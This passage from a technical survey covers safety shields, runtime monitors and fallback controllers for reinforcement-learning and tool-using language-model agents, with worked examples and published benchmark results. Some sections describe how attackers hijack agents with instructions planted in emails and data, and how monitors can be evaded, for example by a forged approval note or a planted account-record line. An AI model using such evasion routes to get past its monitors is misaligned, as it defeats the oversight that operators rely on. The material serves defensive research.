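In the shop, the state could consist of the total paid and whether an approval exists. If each payment call pays exactly once, the algorithm marks only the violations themselves, because the agent can always stop paying. The shield then blocks any unapproved payment that would take the total above 100 euros, and a runtime monitor could do the same without an environment model. Looking ahead matters if a payment can repeat. Suppose the software retries once when a call times out, although the first attempt may already have paid. A call for 60 euros can then pay 120, so the shield blocks every unapproved first payment above 50 euros. If the software retries without limit, any unapproved payment could repeat until the total passes 100 euros,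 so the shield blocks them all.

The main drawback of the classical shield is that it can block almost every action in a random environment, where almost any action may have some unlikely outcome that leads to harm. Heck and colleagues tested an agent trained only for reward in a corridor of 15 squares with a pit and a slippery floor. Without a shield, the agent fell into the pit with probability 0.125. The classical shield reduced this to zero but left only 2% of the agent's choices unchanged. If no policy can bring the risk to zero, the starting state lies outside the winning region and the guarantee no longer holds. Heck and colleagues' version of the shield then allows only the actions that keep the risk at its minimum.

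### Offering actions or correcting them

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions to pick from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. The grammar that limits a refund agent to valid amounts works like a pre-shield, provided the surrounding program rebuilds the grammar before each call. A payment program that rejects forbidden calls works like a post-shield whose replacement action is to do nothing.

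*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compares pre-shields and post-shields for an agent in training. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can distort learning, since the agent may receive a reward for an action it did not choose. The designer of a post-shield also has to decide what replaces an unsafe action, which could be the least risky action available, the safe action with the highest expected reward, or a fixed action such as braking.

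If the policy outputs probabilities, a post-shield can change those instead of a single choice. Heck and colleagues use a version that sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and rescales the rest. For example, if an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the shield blocks the first, the others rise to 0.75 and 0.25. If the agent put all the probability on blocked actions, the shield chooses uniformly among the allowed ones. Heck and colleagues show how to convert either kind of shield into the other, so the results below apply to both.

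### Allowing a little risk at each step

Suppose the robot slides with probability 0.05 each time it moves from an icy square. If it steps onto B2 and then heads straight for row A, it falls only if it slides twice in a row, which has probability 0.0025. An operator might accept that risk for a shorter route, but the classical shield blocks the step.

A *delta-shield*, which researchers introduced in 2020, allows such actions by comparing them with the safest alternative. The *risk* of an action here means the lowest probability of an eventual violation that any policy can achieve after taking it. The original delta-shield allows an action if

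δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action in this state).

With δ = 1, the rule allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0.5 it allows up to twice the minimum risk. If a risk-free action exists, the minimum risk is zero, so for any positive δ the rule blocks every action that carries any risk, including the step onto B2. An additive version avoids this by allowing a fixed amount of risk above the minimum.

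Pranger and Könighofer use a simpler rule that allows every action whose risk is at most a fixed threshold. If no action qualifies, their pre-shield allows the least risky ones. They implement the rule in TempestPy, a Python library that connects the shield-building program Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies an environment model, a safety property and a threshold. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, then looks up the values as the agent acts. If some branches of the model are adversarial, TempestPy treats the model as a stochastic game and takes the worst case over the opponent's choices.

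Pranger and Könighofer tried TempestPy on two grid tasks, averaging five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With a shield threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early and fell in only a few times, while an agent without a shield kept falling in throughout training. In the second, a patrolling opponent tried to catch the agent. With a shield threshold of zero, the agent learned to reach its goal while avoiding the opponent, but an agent without a shield never learned to avoid the opponent. Both tasks come from MiniGridSafe, a companion library that generates their models automatically. For other tasks, the user has to write the model and the code that translates observations into its states. TempestPy stores every state separately, which limits it to small models.

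This kind of shield doesn't limit the risk of a whole run when its threshold is above zero. Heck and colleagues give a counterexample, shown here with descriptive names.

```
START     careful    MIDDLE
          hasty      0.1 HARM     0.9 MIDDLE
MIDDLE    careful    END
          hasty      0.1 HARM     0.9 END
END       only move  0.1 HARM     0.9 FINE
```

Suppose the overall limit is 0.2. An agent that is always careful causes harm with probability 0.1, the unavoidable risk at the end. If it is hasty once, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is within the limit. If it is hasty twice, the probability is 0.271, which exceeds it. But each hasty move on its own has a risk of 0.19, so a delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, as does a threshold of 0.2 for each action. In a longer model with ten such choices in a row, every hasty move would still have a risk of 0.19, but an agent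 that took them all would cause harm with probability 0.69.

Each risk calculation wrongly assumes that the agent will take the safest actions from then on, when the shield lets it do otherwise. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields enforce the threshold whatever the environment does. Under this assumption, that is true of each action, but it is true of a whole run in general only if the threshold is zero. Delta-shields can also be too strict. Heck and colleagues construct a model in which the delta-shield blocks an action even though no policy breaks the overall limit.

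Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed set of recorded runs. It allows actions whose worst-case risk is below a threshold, and they call a policy safe if it uses only such actions. They state that the shield ignores past risk to keep the calculation manageable. The policy that is hasty twice would therefore count as safe at a threshold of 0.2, even though its total risk is 0.271.

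Blocking individually risky actions with this shield still helps in practice. Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four tasks and found that learning methods generally did better with the shield when data was scarce. In a Pacman-like maze, the worst 1% of repetitions with the shield did better on average than all repetitions without it. But these experiments don't show that limiting the risk of each action limits the risk of the whole run.

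### Why no shield can do everything

In the counterexample, memory solves the problem. The shield can allow a hasty move in MIDDLE only if the agent was careful in START. Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that use the full history of the run, including the probabilities that the agent assigned to its actions at each step. They consider two requirements for a violation limit ν:

- *Safety*: for every policy, the violation probability with the shield in place is at most ν.
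- *Permissiveness*: if a policy's own violation probability is at most ν, the shield never changes what it does.

The classical shield meets both requirements when ν = 0. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield meets both. For ν = 0.5, one such model has only five states.

```
START    chance picks     0.5 LEFT         0.5 RIGHT
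LEFT     agent picks      calm -> FINE     risky -> HARM
RIGHT    agent picks      calm -> FINE     risky -> HARM
```

| Policy | In LEFT | In RIGHT | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on the left | Risky | Calm | 0.5 |
| Risk on the right | Calm | Risky | 0.5 |
| Risk on both sides | Risky | Risky | 1 |

The first two policies are within the limit, so a permissive shield must let each of them act unchanged. It must therefore allow the risky action in both LEFT and RIGHT. Now suppose the agent uses the third policy. Whether the run goes to LEFT or RIGHT, the shield receives the same observations as it would from the policy that takes its risk on that side, so it allows the action. The agent then causes harm with probability 1, so a permissive shield can't be safe.

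The same idea works for other limits. For ν = 0.2, START could lead to LEFT, RIGHT and HARM with probability 0.1 each, and to FINE with probability 0.7. Taking the risk on one side then gives a harm probability of exactly 0.2, and taking it on both sides gives 0.3.

The theorem depends on the shield observing only one run, whereas the violation probability is defined over all the runs a policy could produce. A program that could read the whole policy in advance could use closed-loop verification to compute this probability and replace the policy only if it exceeded the limit. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero, because one run that could end in harm is enough to show that the policy is unsafe.

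### What a shield can still guarantee

Heck and colleagues then relax each requirement in turn. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible on all the paths the run did not take, while their *pessimistic* shield assumes that it behaves as dangerously as possible there.

Both need two numbers for each state *s*: the lowest and highest probabilities of a violation that any policy can produce from there, *V*ₘᵢₙ(*s*) and *V*ₘₐₓ(*s*). If the agent proposes a distribution *d* over actions, *Q*ₘᵢₙ(*s*, *d*) and *Q*ₘₐₓ(*s*, *d*) are the lowest and highest probabilities that remain possible if it draws its next action from *d*. The shields then keep running totals along the path:

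incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(*h*ₖ) · [*Q*ₘᵢₙ(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ) − *V*ₘᵢₙ(*s*ₖ)],

incurred safety = Σₖ Pr(*h*ₖ) · [*V*ₘₐₓ(*s*ₖ) − *Q*ₘₐₓ(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ)].

Here *s*ₖ is the state at step *k*, *d*ₖ is the distribution used there, and Pr(*h*ₖ) is the probability of the path that led to *s*ₖ. The optimistic shield allows a proposal as long as the incurred risk is at most ν − *V*ₘᵢₙ(START). The pessimistic shield allows one only if the incurred safety is at least *V*ₘₐₓ(START) − ν. When a proposal fails the test, either shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

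Heck and colleagues illustrate this with the hasty and careful moves and a limit of 0.2. In START, the agent proposes to choose each move with equal probability.

- For the optimistic shield, the lowest possible risk rises from 0.1 to 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.045, within the budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the shield allows the proposal.
- For the pessimistic shield, the highest possible risk falls from 0.271 to 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.0405, short of the required 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so the shield blocks the proposal.

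Either decision can be wrong, depending on what the agent would do next. If the agent is always hasty in MIDDLE, its total risk is 0.2305, which is above the limit. The optimistic shield still never intervenes, because the incurred risk reaches only 0.0855 on the path with a hasty first move and 0.09 on the path with a careful one. Each path is within the budget of 0.1, but the extra risk over both paths together is 0.1305. If the agent is always careful in MIDDLE, its total risk is only 0.145, so the pessimistic shield has blocked a safe policy. The pessimistic shield is less strict after a careful first move, which gives an incurred safety of 0.081, and then allows a hasty move in MIDDLE, for a total risk of 0.19.

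The optimistic shield is thus permissive but not safe, whereas the pessimistic shield gives up permissiveness for safety. A designer can allow more than the pessimistic shield does, and still be safe, by deciding in advance how to divide the permitted risk between states. In the model with LEFT and RIGHT, a shield could allow the risky action with probability at most *p* in LEFT and at most 1 − *p* in RIGHT. The probability of harm is then at most 0.5 · *p* + 0.5 · (1 − *p*) = 0.5. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*, because it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Each value of *p* gives a different saturated shield, and none allows everything that another does. They prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no general algorithm for computing one.

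A program can extend the classical shield step by step, using a log of what an agent has tried. It goes through the log and allows each recorded choice, after the same history, only if even the most dangerous policy the extended shield permits would stay within the risk limit. The order matters, because an unimportant choice early in the log can use up some of the allowed risk that a more useful choice needs later.

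The program can also build the shield while the agent is working, but it must wait until the end of each run to change the list. If it updated the list during a run, the agent could get the risky action approved at either LEFT or RIGHT, whichever it reached by chance, and the shield would allow the harm in both cases.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on the corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a battery-powered device that has to serve requests. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. For each model, they used three agents (one trained only for reward, one trained to be cautious and one that chose at random) and three limits. The table shows part of the results, with each cell giving the probability of a violation and the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

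| Model and agent | Limit | Classical | Additive delta-shield | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, reward only | 0.1 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Corridor, reward only | 0.2 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 97% |
| Device, reward only | 0.05 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Small drone grid, reward only | 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Small drone grid, random | 0.2 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% |
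| Large drone grid, reward only | 0.2 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

The additive delta-shield broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. The original delta-shield allowed no risk, because every model had a policy with zero risk. The pessimistic shield was also too cautious, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive delta-shield. The shields built from logs always stayed within the limit, as the theory guarantees, and were usually the least restrictive of the shields that did. The exceptions are in the last two rows of the table, where the delta-shield happened to be both safe and less restrictive.

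The log came from one million steps of the same agent that the shield then controlled. This favours the method, because a different agent would make choices that the log doesn't contain, and the shield would replace them. The random agent on the small drone grid suggests what might happen. It seldom repeats a long history, and the shield built from its log did no better than the classical shield. Shields that use only the current state can generalise from less data. They did better for this agent, leaving 81% of its choices unchanged at the same limit, but in many other cases they allowed much less.

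The shields took little computing time or memory in these tests. Even the slowest, which updated its list as the agent worked, handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

### Robust shielding and the impossibility theorem

A month later, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presented a shield described as both sound and optimal. According to the abstract, every policy the shield admits is safe, and it admits every safe policy. The theorem seems to rule out exactly this. The paper's shields work on robust MDPs, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in certain sets. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which each set has one member, so the model with LEFT and RIGHT is within their scope.

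The shield gives the agent a *violation budget*, which starts at the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action and proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if the average of these budgets, under the worst permitted probabilities, is no higher than the current budget. A violation counts as a budget of 1, and no state may receive less than an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from it.

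In the model with LEFT and RIGHT, an agent that plans to take its risk on the left requests a budget of 1 in LEFT and 0 in RIGHT. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts. The agent then has enough budget for the risky action if the run goes to LEFT, and none if it goes to RIGHT. An agent that plans to take its risk on the right requests the reverse. An agent that plans to take the risk on both sides needs a budget of 1 in each, which averages 1, so the shield rejects the request.

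Budgets also let the shield allow one hasty move but block a second. After a hasty move in START, the remaining budget in MIDDLE is at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.11. A second hasty move needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. After a careful move in START, the full 0.2 remains, which is enough for a hasty move in MIDDLE.

The budget meets the conditions for a supermartingale certificate, described in the previous section, so the probability of a violation is at most the initial budget.

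These results are compatible with the theorem because the definitions differ in two ways. Heck and colleagues' shield receives only the history and the proposed action probabilities. In START, all three policies propose the same probabilities, so the shield can't distinguish them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield also receives the requested budgets, which reveal what the agent plans to do on paths the run may never take.

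The second difference is in what "optimal" means. For Heck and colleagues, a permissive shield leaves every safe policy unchanged. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a weaker formal definition, which requires only that for every safe policy there is some policy that obeys the shield and earns nearly the same reward, whatever the true probabilities are. A learning agent can look for that policy, but the definition doesn't guarantee that a finished policy, which outputs actions but no budgets, will run unchanged.

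A program could supply the missing budgets for such a policy. If it used only the history and the proposed actions, the program and the budget check would together form a shield in Heck and colleagues' sense, and the theorem would apply to it. For instance, a program that always divided the budget equally would give LEFT and RIGHT 0.5 each. The shield would then refuse the risky action with probability 1 on either side, even to an agent that took the risk on only one. The two sets of results therefore conflict only if a reader takes the abstract's claim to mean that the shield never interferes with an existing safe policy.

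The optimality result also depends on how accurate the risk bounds are. Let *e* be the largest error in these bounds, and *m* the margin between the overall limit and the bound in the starting state. If the total reward always lies between −*B* and *B*, the loss from using the shield is at most 2*B* · *e*/(*e* + *m*). The loss is zero if the bounds are exact, but with *e* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.09 it could be as large as 0.2*B*. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the budgets in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best safe policy.

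Their experiments address a different weakness of shields: the true probabilities are usually unknown. They sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times and computed an interval for every transition probability. The intervals were wide enough to contain all the true values with 95% confidence, and the shield's guarantee holds with the same confidence. For comparison, they built another shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

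The shields were tested on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game. When samples were few, the shield that used observed frequencies as the true probabilities often broke the safety limit, although its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit. They were restrictive at first, and on one Pacman version the intervals from small samples were too wide to build any shield. With more data, agents with robust shields earned nearly as much reward as agents with a shield built from the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 test runs, so these results can reveal a badly unsafe shield, but only the proof can establish that the violation probability is small.

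Samples also can't show that a transition is impossible. If a slide into the pit never appears in the data, the interval for its probability narrows with more samples but never shrinks to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has at least some known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough samples make it unlikely that an existing transition went unseen. For the shop, the software's documentation might list everything that can happen to a payment. A minimum probability would be harder to justify, because an attack that nobody has tried yet doesn't appear in the logs.

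## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A *runtime monitor* checks the trace so far and the agent's proposed next action against a set of rules, and may block that action. Unlike a shield, it does not use an environment model.

### Turning a rule into an automaton

In temporal logic, the refund rule reads

always: if *paid* > 100, then once *approval*,

where "once" means at this step or an earlier one. The monitor doesn't have to store the whole trace to evaluate this, because

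once *approval* (now) = *approval* (now) or once *approval* (one step ago).

The monitor therefore stores a single bit and updates it at every step, instead of searching through the past. It also stores the total paid. It needs no memory for "always", because it stops the run the first time the condition would fail. The stored values are the state of an *automaton*, a machine that reads the trace one step at a time and changes state by fixed rules.

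In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider writes such automata as lists of conditions and updates. If no line in the list fits the proposed action, the monitor stops the run. The refund monitor needs three lines, and the shop runs a separate copy for each refund request.

```
Start: paid = 0, approved = false

staff record an approval              ->  approved = true
pay a, if a > 0 and
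   (paid + a <= 100 or approved)      ->  paid = paid + a
any step other than these two kinds   ->  no change
```

Without the condition *a* > 0, a call for −60 euros would lower the recorded total and allow further payments. The two traces below contain the same events in a different order.

| Step | Good trace | State afterwards | Bad trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay 60 | 60 paid, not approved | Pay 60 | 60 paid, not approved |
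| 2 | Staff approve | 60 paid, approved | Pay 60 | No line fits, so the run stops |
| 3 | Pay 60 | 120 paid, approved | (Staff would have approved) | |

The automaton protects the shop only if it receives every payment call and the agent cannot change its stored values. Schneider lists both as assumptions, and warns that a program may have many ways to do the same thing, some of them well hidden. If the shop's agent can reach the bank through a general-purpose web tool, that route has to count as "pay" too. The check and the update must also happen as one step. Otherwise two calls for 60 euros that arrive together could both be checked against a total of zero.

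Sometimes a fault deletes part of the trace before the monitor reads it. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) uses probabilities to fill such gaps. In its example, a Mars rover misses a message from Earth. In the rover's normal state, a routine ping has probability 0.9 and a stop command has probability 0.03, so the rover can infer that the message was probably a ping. A worst-case guarantee must also cover the less likely possibilities. The refund monitor would therefore have to assume that the missing step could have been a payment of any size the rule allowed, and block every further unapproved payment on that request.

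### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop the run can enforce safety properties and no others. He starts from the fact that such a monitor observes only one run, so the rule it enforces must classify each run by itself. This excludes restrictions on information flow, because whether one value reveals another depends on how the two vary across all possible runs. A limit on the probability of a violation cannot be checked from a single run either, a fact that Heck and colleagues also use in their impossibility theorem for shields.

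The monitor must also decide using only the steps taken so far. A run can end at any moment, so the monitor must not let through a partial trace that breaks the rule, even if a later step could repair it. The monitor rejects a run after finitely many steps, if at all, so every forbidden run must have a finite beginning that already shows the violation. Rules that meet these conditions are exactly the safety properties.

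Some safety properties can't be enforced by stopping the agent. "Every customer gets an answer within 48 hours" is a safety property, but the deadline still passes if the agent is stopped. Schneider makes this point about limits on how long a user may wait for a resource, and notes that the problem disappears if the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login within three time units of a failure" by refusing the login, but it can't enforce "every request leads to a delivery within three time units", because the violation occurs at a tick of the clock, which it can't prevent. Roughly, a safety property is enforceable if a program can check it on partial traces and every violation happens at an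 action the monitor can prevent. For rules given as finite automata, an algorithm can decide in advance whether a monitor can enforce them.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study monitors that can not only stop a run but also suppress an action or insert one of their own. They require the monitor to let through only what obeys the rule, and to preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it. Under these requirements, these monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules of other kinds.

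Suppose the shop requires an entry in its accounts after every payment. A trace that ends just after a payment breaks this rule, but the next step could repair it, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the run would have to refuse all payments. An editing monitor can hold a payment back until the agent submits the entry and then release both, or it can write the entry itself. The mathematical model assumes the sequence of actions the program attempts is fixed in advance. But a real agent may wait for the bank's reply before doing anything else, in which case holding the payment back would leave the agent and the monitor waiting for each other.

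Inserting actions also helps with deadlines. If the shop can always send a standard answer within an hour, the monitor can meet a 48-hour deadline by sending one to any customer who has waited 47 hours. The monitor must act early enough for the remedy to take effect before the rule is broken.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Control engineers use the same idea in the *Simplex* arrangement. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A second controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A switch monitors the system's state and hands control to the simple controller when necessary. The proof covers only the simple controller and the switch, so it holds however large or unpredictable the neural network is.

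Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at distance *d* with speed *v*. The simple controller brakes with deceleration *b* and needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop the car. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with *b* = 5 m/s², that distance is 40 metres. If the switch to the simple controller happened only 30 metres from the obstacle, the car would hit it at 10 metres per second, even though the controller worked correctly.

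Switching at exactly 40 metres is also too late if the switch checks the state only every *T* seconds. Until the next check, the unverified controller might accelerate as hard as the car can, at a rate *a*. The car would then cover *vT* + *aT*²/2 and reach a speed of *v* + *aT*, from which it would still have to stop. The switch may therefore leave the unverified controller in charge only if

*d* ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

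With *a* = 2 m/s², the right-hand side is 42.8 metres at ten checks per second and 69.4 metres at one check per second, so a switch that checks less often takes control away much earlier.

This prevents every collision, provided the car starts in a state from which braking can stop it in time. If the inequality holds at a check, braking will still suffice at the next check, whatever the unverified controller does in between. If the inequality fails, the switch brakes at once, and the previous check ensured that this is still in time. The argument assumes nothing about the unverified controller except that it cannot exceed the car's maximum acceleration. It also requires *b* to be the weakest braking the car might have. If ice reduced braking to 2 m/s², a car that began to brake 42.8 metres from the obstacle would hit it at about 15 metres per second.

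The Simplex switch is stricter than a shield because it accepts only states from which one particular controller can stay safe, but it doesn't require computing a winning region.

The shop's 100-euro limit doesn't require an early switch, because handing the case to a human is a safe fallback until the last call. For an agent that rebuilds the order database, as for the car, the fallback may stop being available earlier. If the fallback is to restore a backup, the switch has to happen before the agent can delete that backup.

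### Rules for language-model agents

Several tools now apply monitors to tool calls. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. The refund limit could look like this:

```
rule @refund_limit
trigger pay
check over_limit_without_approval
enforce stop
end
```

The software checks the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. It can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a fixed action, or tell the language model to reconsider. Only stopping and suitable fixed actions can support a worst-case guarantee, since a user may approve by mistake and an attacker may persuade the model. A rule's condition is an ordinary Python function that receives the user's request and the trace so far. In this example, that function would do all the refund automaton's bookkeeping, and the rule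 language would not detect an error in it.

Wang and colleagues gave 750 risky instructions in 25 categories to an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the researchers' rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper gives the rate as over 90%, which matches these counts only if two categories are excluded. The 58 programs in those categories turned out not to contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. In another category, the rules missed 22 of 25 programs that leak secrets through side channels. The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs by hand, judged 58 of them harmless, and let those run.

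Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks, so the results cover only dangers that somebody had anticipated. For an agent that controls a robot arm, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the agent had carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the car always obeyed the law with the rules in place.

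OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, which caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the robot arm, the paper reports a precision (the share of alarms that were justified) of 95.56% and a recall (the share of risky cases caught) of 70.96%. It also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which cannot be right because that share is the recall. Some of the rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in its examples, and others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

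The driving rules use fixed distances. A handwritten rule adjusts the car's following and stopping distances when the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres, and a rule written by o1 stops the car suddenly if an obstacle is within 5 metres. With the braking figures used above, a car can stop within 10 metres from at most 36 km/h, and within 5 metres from about 25 km/h. The driving software also plans its own braking, which may be why such rules pass the tests. They would work only at low speed as the switch in a Simplex arrangement.

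Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a complete run of the agent. The checking time doesn't include waiting for a user, a fixed action or another answer from the language model.

### What recorded attacks can test

A monitor's usefulness also depends on how often it stops legitimate work. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured this by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic with data and time limits. Most of the runs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other data to hijack an agent. The runs also include 483 attacks from STAC, each a sequence of tool calls in which only the last looks harmful.

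Five general rules each required approval before one type of action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, and in 52.4% it fired before the harmful call. On STAC, the rules flagged the final step in 71.8% of attacks. But they also fired in 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). On the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

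Much of this is due to the recorded traces. AgentDojo gives the user only one message, before the agent starts, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. Because none of its runs contains an approval, the rule "no payment without approval" becomes "no payment", and a plain list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. Only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks include an approval call, and neither collection has timestamps, so neither can be used to test rules such as "within 24 hours of consent". Recording approvals is feasible, since in another benchmark, τ-bench, the agent must ask before it changes anything, and 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs include the user's permission before a change.

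Kekatos and colleagues got better results from a rule that uses information the traces do contain. It flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared in earlier account data. The table compares three rules on the banking tasks. Its last column gives the share of originally flagged runs that each rule misses once an attacker plants a line that looks like an account record.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Escape with a planted line |
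|---|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Transfer to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| The same, counting only answers to the agent's own lookups | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The second and third rules give identical results on the original recordings and differ only under an attack aimed at the monitor itself. The third rule is still vulnerable to an attacker who controls the lookup tool. For the shop, the equivalent of the planted line is a forged approval note in a customer's message, so the refund monitor must accept approvals only from the staff's own system, which the agent cannot write to.

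The 24.0% comes from only 25 harmless banking runs with GPT-4o, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 43%. Across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models, the second rule removed 75 of the first rule's false alarms and added none, which is firmer evidence that it is an improvement.

The translation from tool names to types of action is another weak point. At first, the keyword "ack", meant to recognise approvals, also matched tool names containing "Slack". Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. On STAC, MonPoly and three other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 attacks. This is good evidence that they evaluate the rules correctly, but not that the translation is correct, because all four used the same translated trace. Replaying recordings also cannot show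 what a live agent would do after a monitor blocked it.

### Monitors that rely on fallible detectors

The monitors described so far check facts such as an amount or a recipient. Other rules depend on judgements, such as whether a message contains confidential information, and a detector can give only a probability that it does. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues use such probabilities to compute an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

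Suppose an agent is about to send a text based on two messages, which contain confidential information with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that rounds each probability to 0 or 1 treats both messages as harmless and lets the agent send the text. But the probability that at least one message is confidential is 0.45 + 0.25 − *q*, where *q* is the probability that both are, and this exceeds 0.5 whenever *q* is below 0.2.

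| How the two cases are related | *q* | At least one is confidential |
|---|---|---|
| The second is confidential only if the first is | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Independent | 0.1125 | 0.59 |
| Never both | 0 | 0.70 |

If nobody knows how they are related, only 0.70 is a safe upper limit. A *linear program* finds this number automatically. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the four possible combinations, *p*₁₁ (both), *p*₁₀ (only the first), *p*₀₁ (only the second) and *p*₀₀ (neither). The program solves

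maximise *p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁,

subject to *p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀ = 0.45, *p*₁₁ + *p*₀₁ = 0.25, a total of 1, and no negative probabilities. Every possible correlation corresponds to one solution of these constraints, so the maximum covers them all. If the engineer knows that the two cases tend to occur together, one more constraint, *q* ≥ 0.1125, lowers the limit to 0.59.

The same method can follow data through several tool calls. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, file A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The agent runs a redaction tool on A, which fails with probability 0.1, then merges the result with B and sends it to an outsider. A leak occurs if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.272. The worst case is 0.3, because A can leak with probability up to 0.1,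 and this need not overlap with the cases where B is sensitive. The difference grows when an agent redacts one file twice. Under independence, both attempts fail with probability 0.01, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true figure may be close to 0.1.

With *n* yes-or-no facts, the linear program has 2ⁿ unknowns, or about a billion for 30 facts. The paper therefore replaces it with a *semidefinite program*, which keeps only one number for each fact and one for each pair. These numbers go in a symmetric table, which for 30 facts has 496 entries on or above the diagonal. Let each *x* be 1 if the corresponding fact is true and 0 otherwise. In any real distribution, the average of (*c*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ)² is never negative, whatever the weights *c*. The new program requires the same of the average computed from the table, and it also requires the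 table to satisfy the given probabilities and the rules that link the facts. Every real distribution meets these conditions, but so do some tables that no distribution could produce. Because the program maximises over this larger set, its answer can be too high but never too low.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested this on recorded agent runs, keeping only those small enough for the exact linear program to compute the correct answers. On Intercode, a collection of command-line tasks, with a limit of 0.5, the semidefinite program blocked exactly the actions whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit. Sampling under the independence assumption blocked only 70% of those actions, as did rounding each probability separately. The semidefinite program took 0.2 seconds on average on Intercode and 0.3 on a second agent benchmark, while Praline, an earlier tool that also allows for correlations, took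 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. On a third benchmark, about leaks in cryptographic software, the semidefinite program was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

The perfect score for blocking follows from the mathematics, because whenever the true worst case exceeds the limit, a bound that is never too low exceeds it too. The experiment adds the finding that the bound was rarely much too high. The experiment does not measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent, because the researchers randomly generated the detector and redaction probabilities for the agent tasks.

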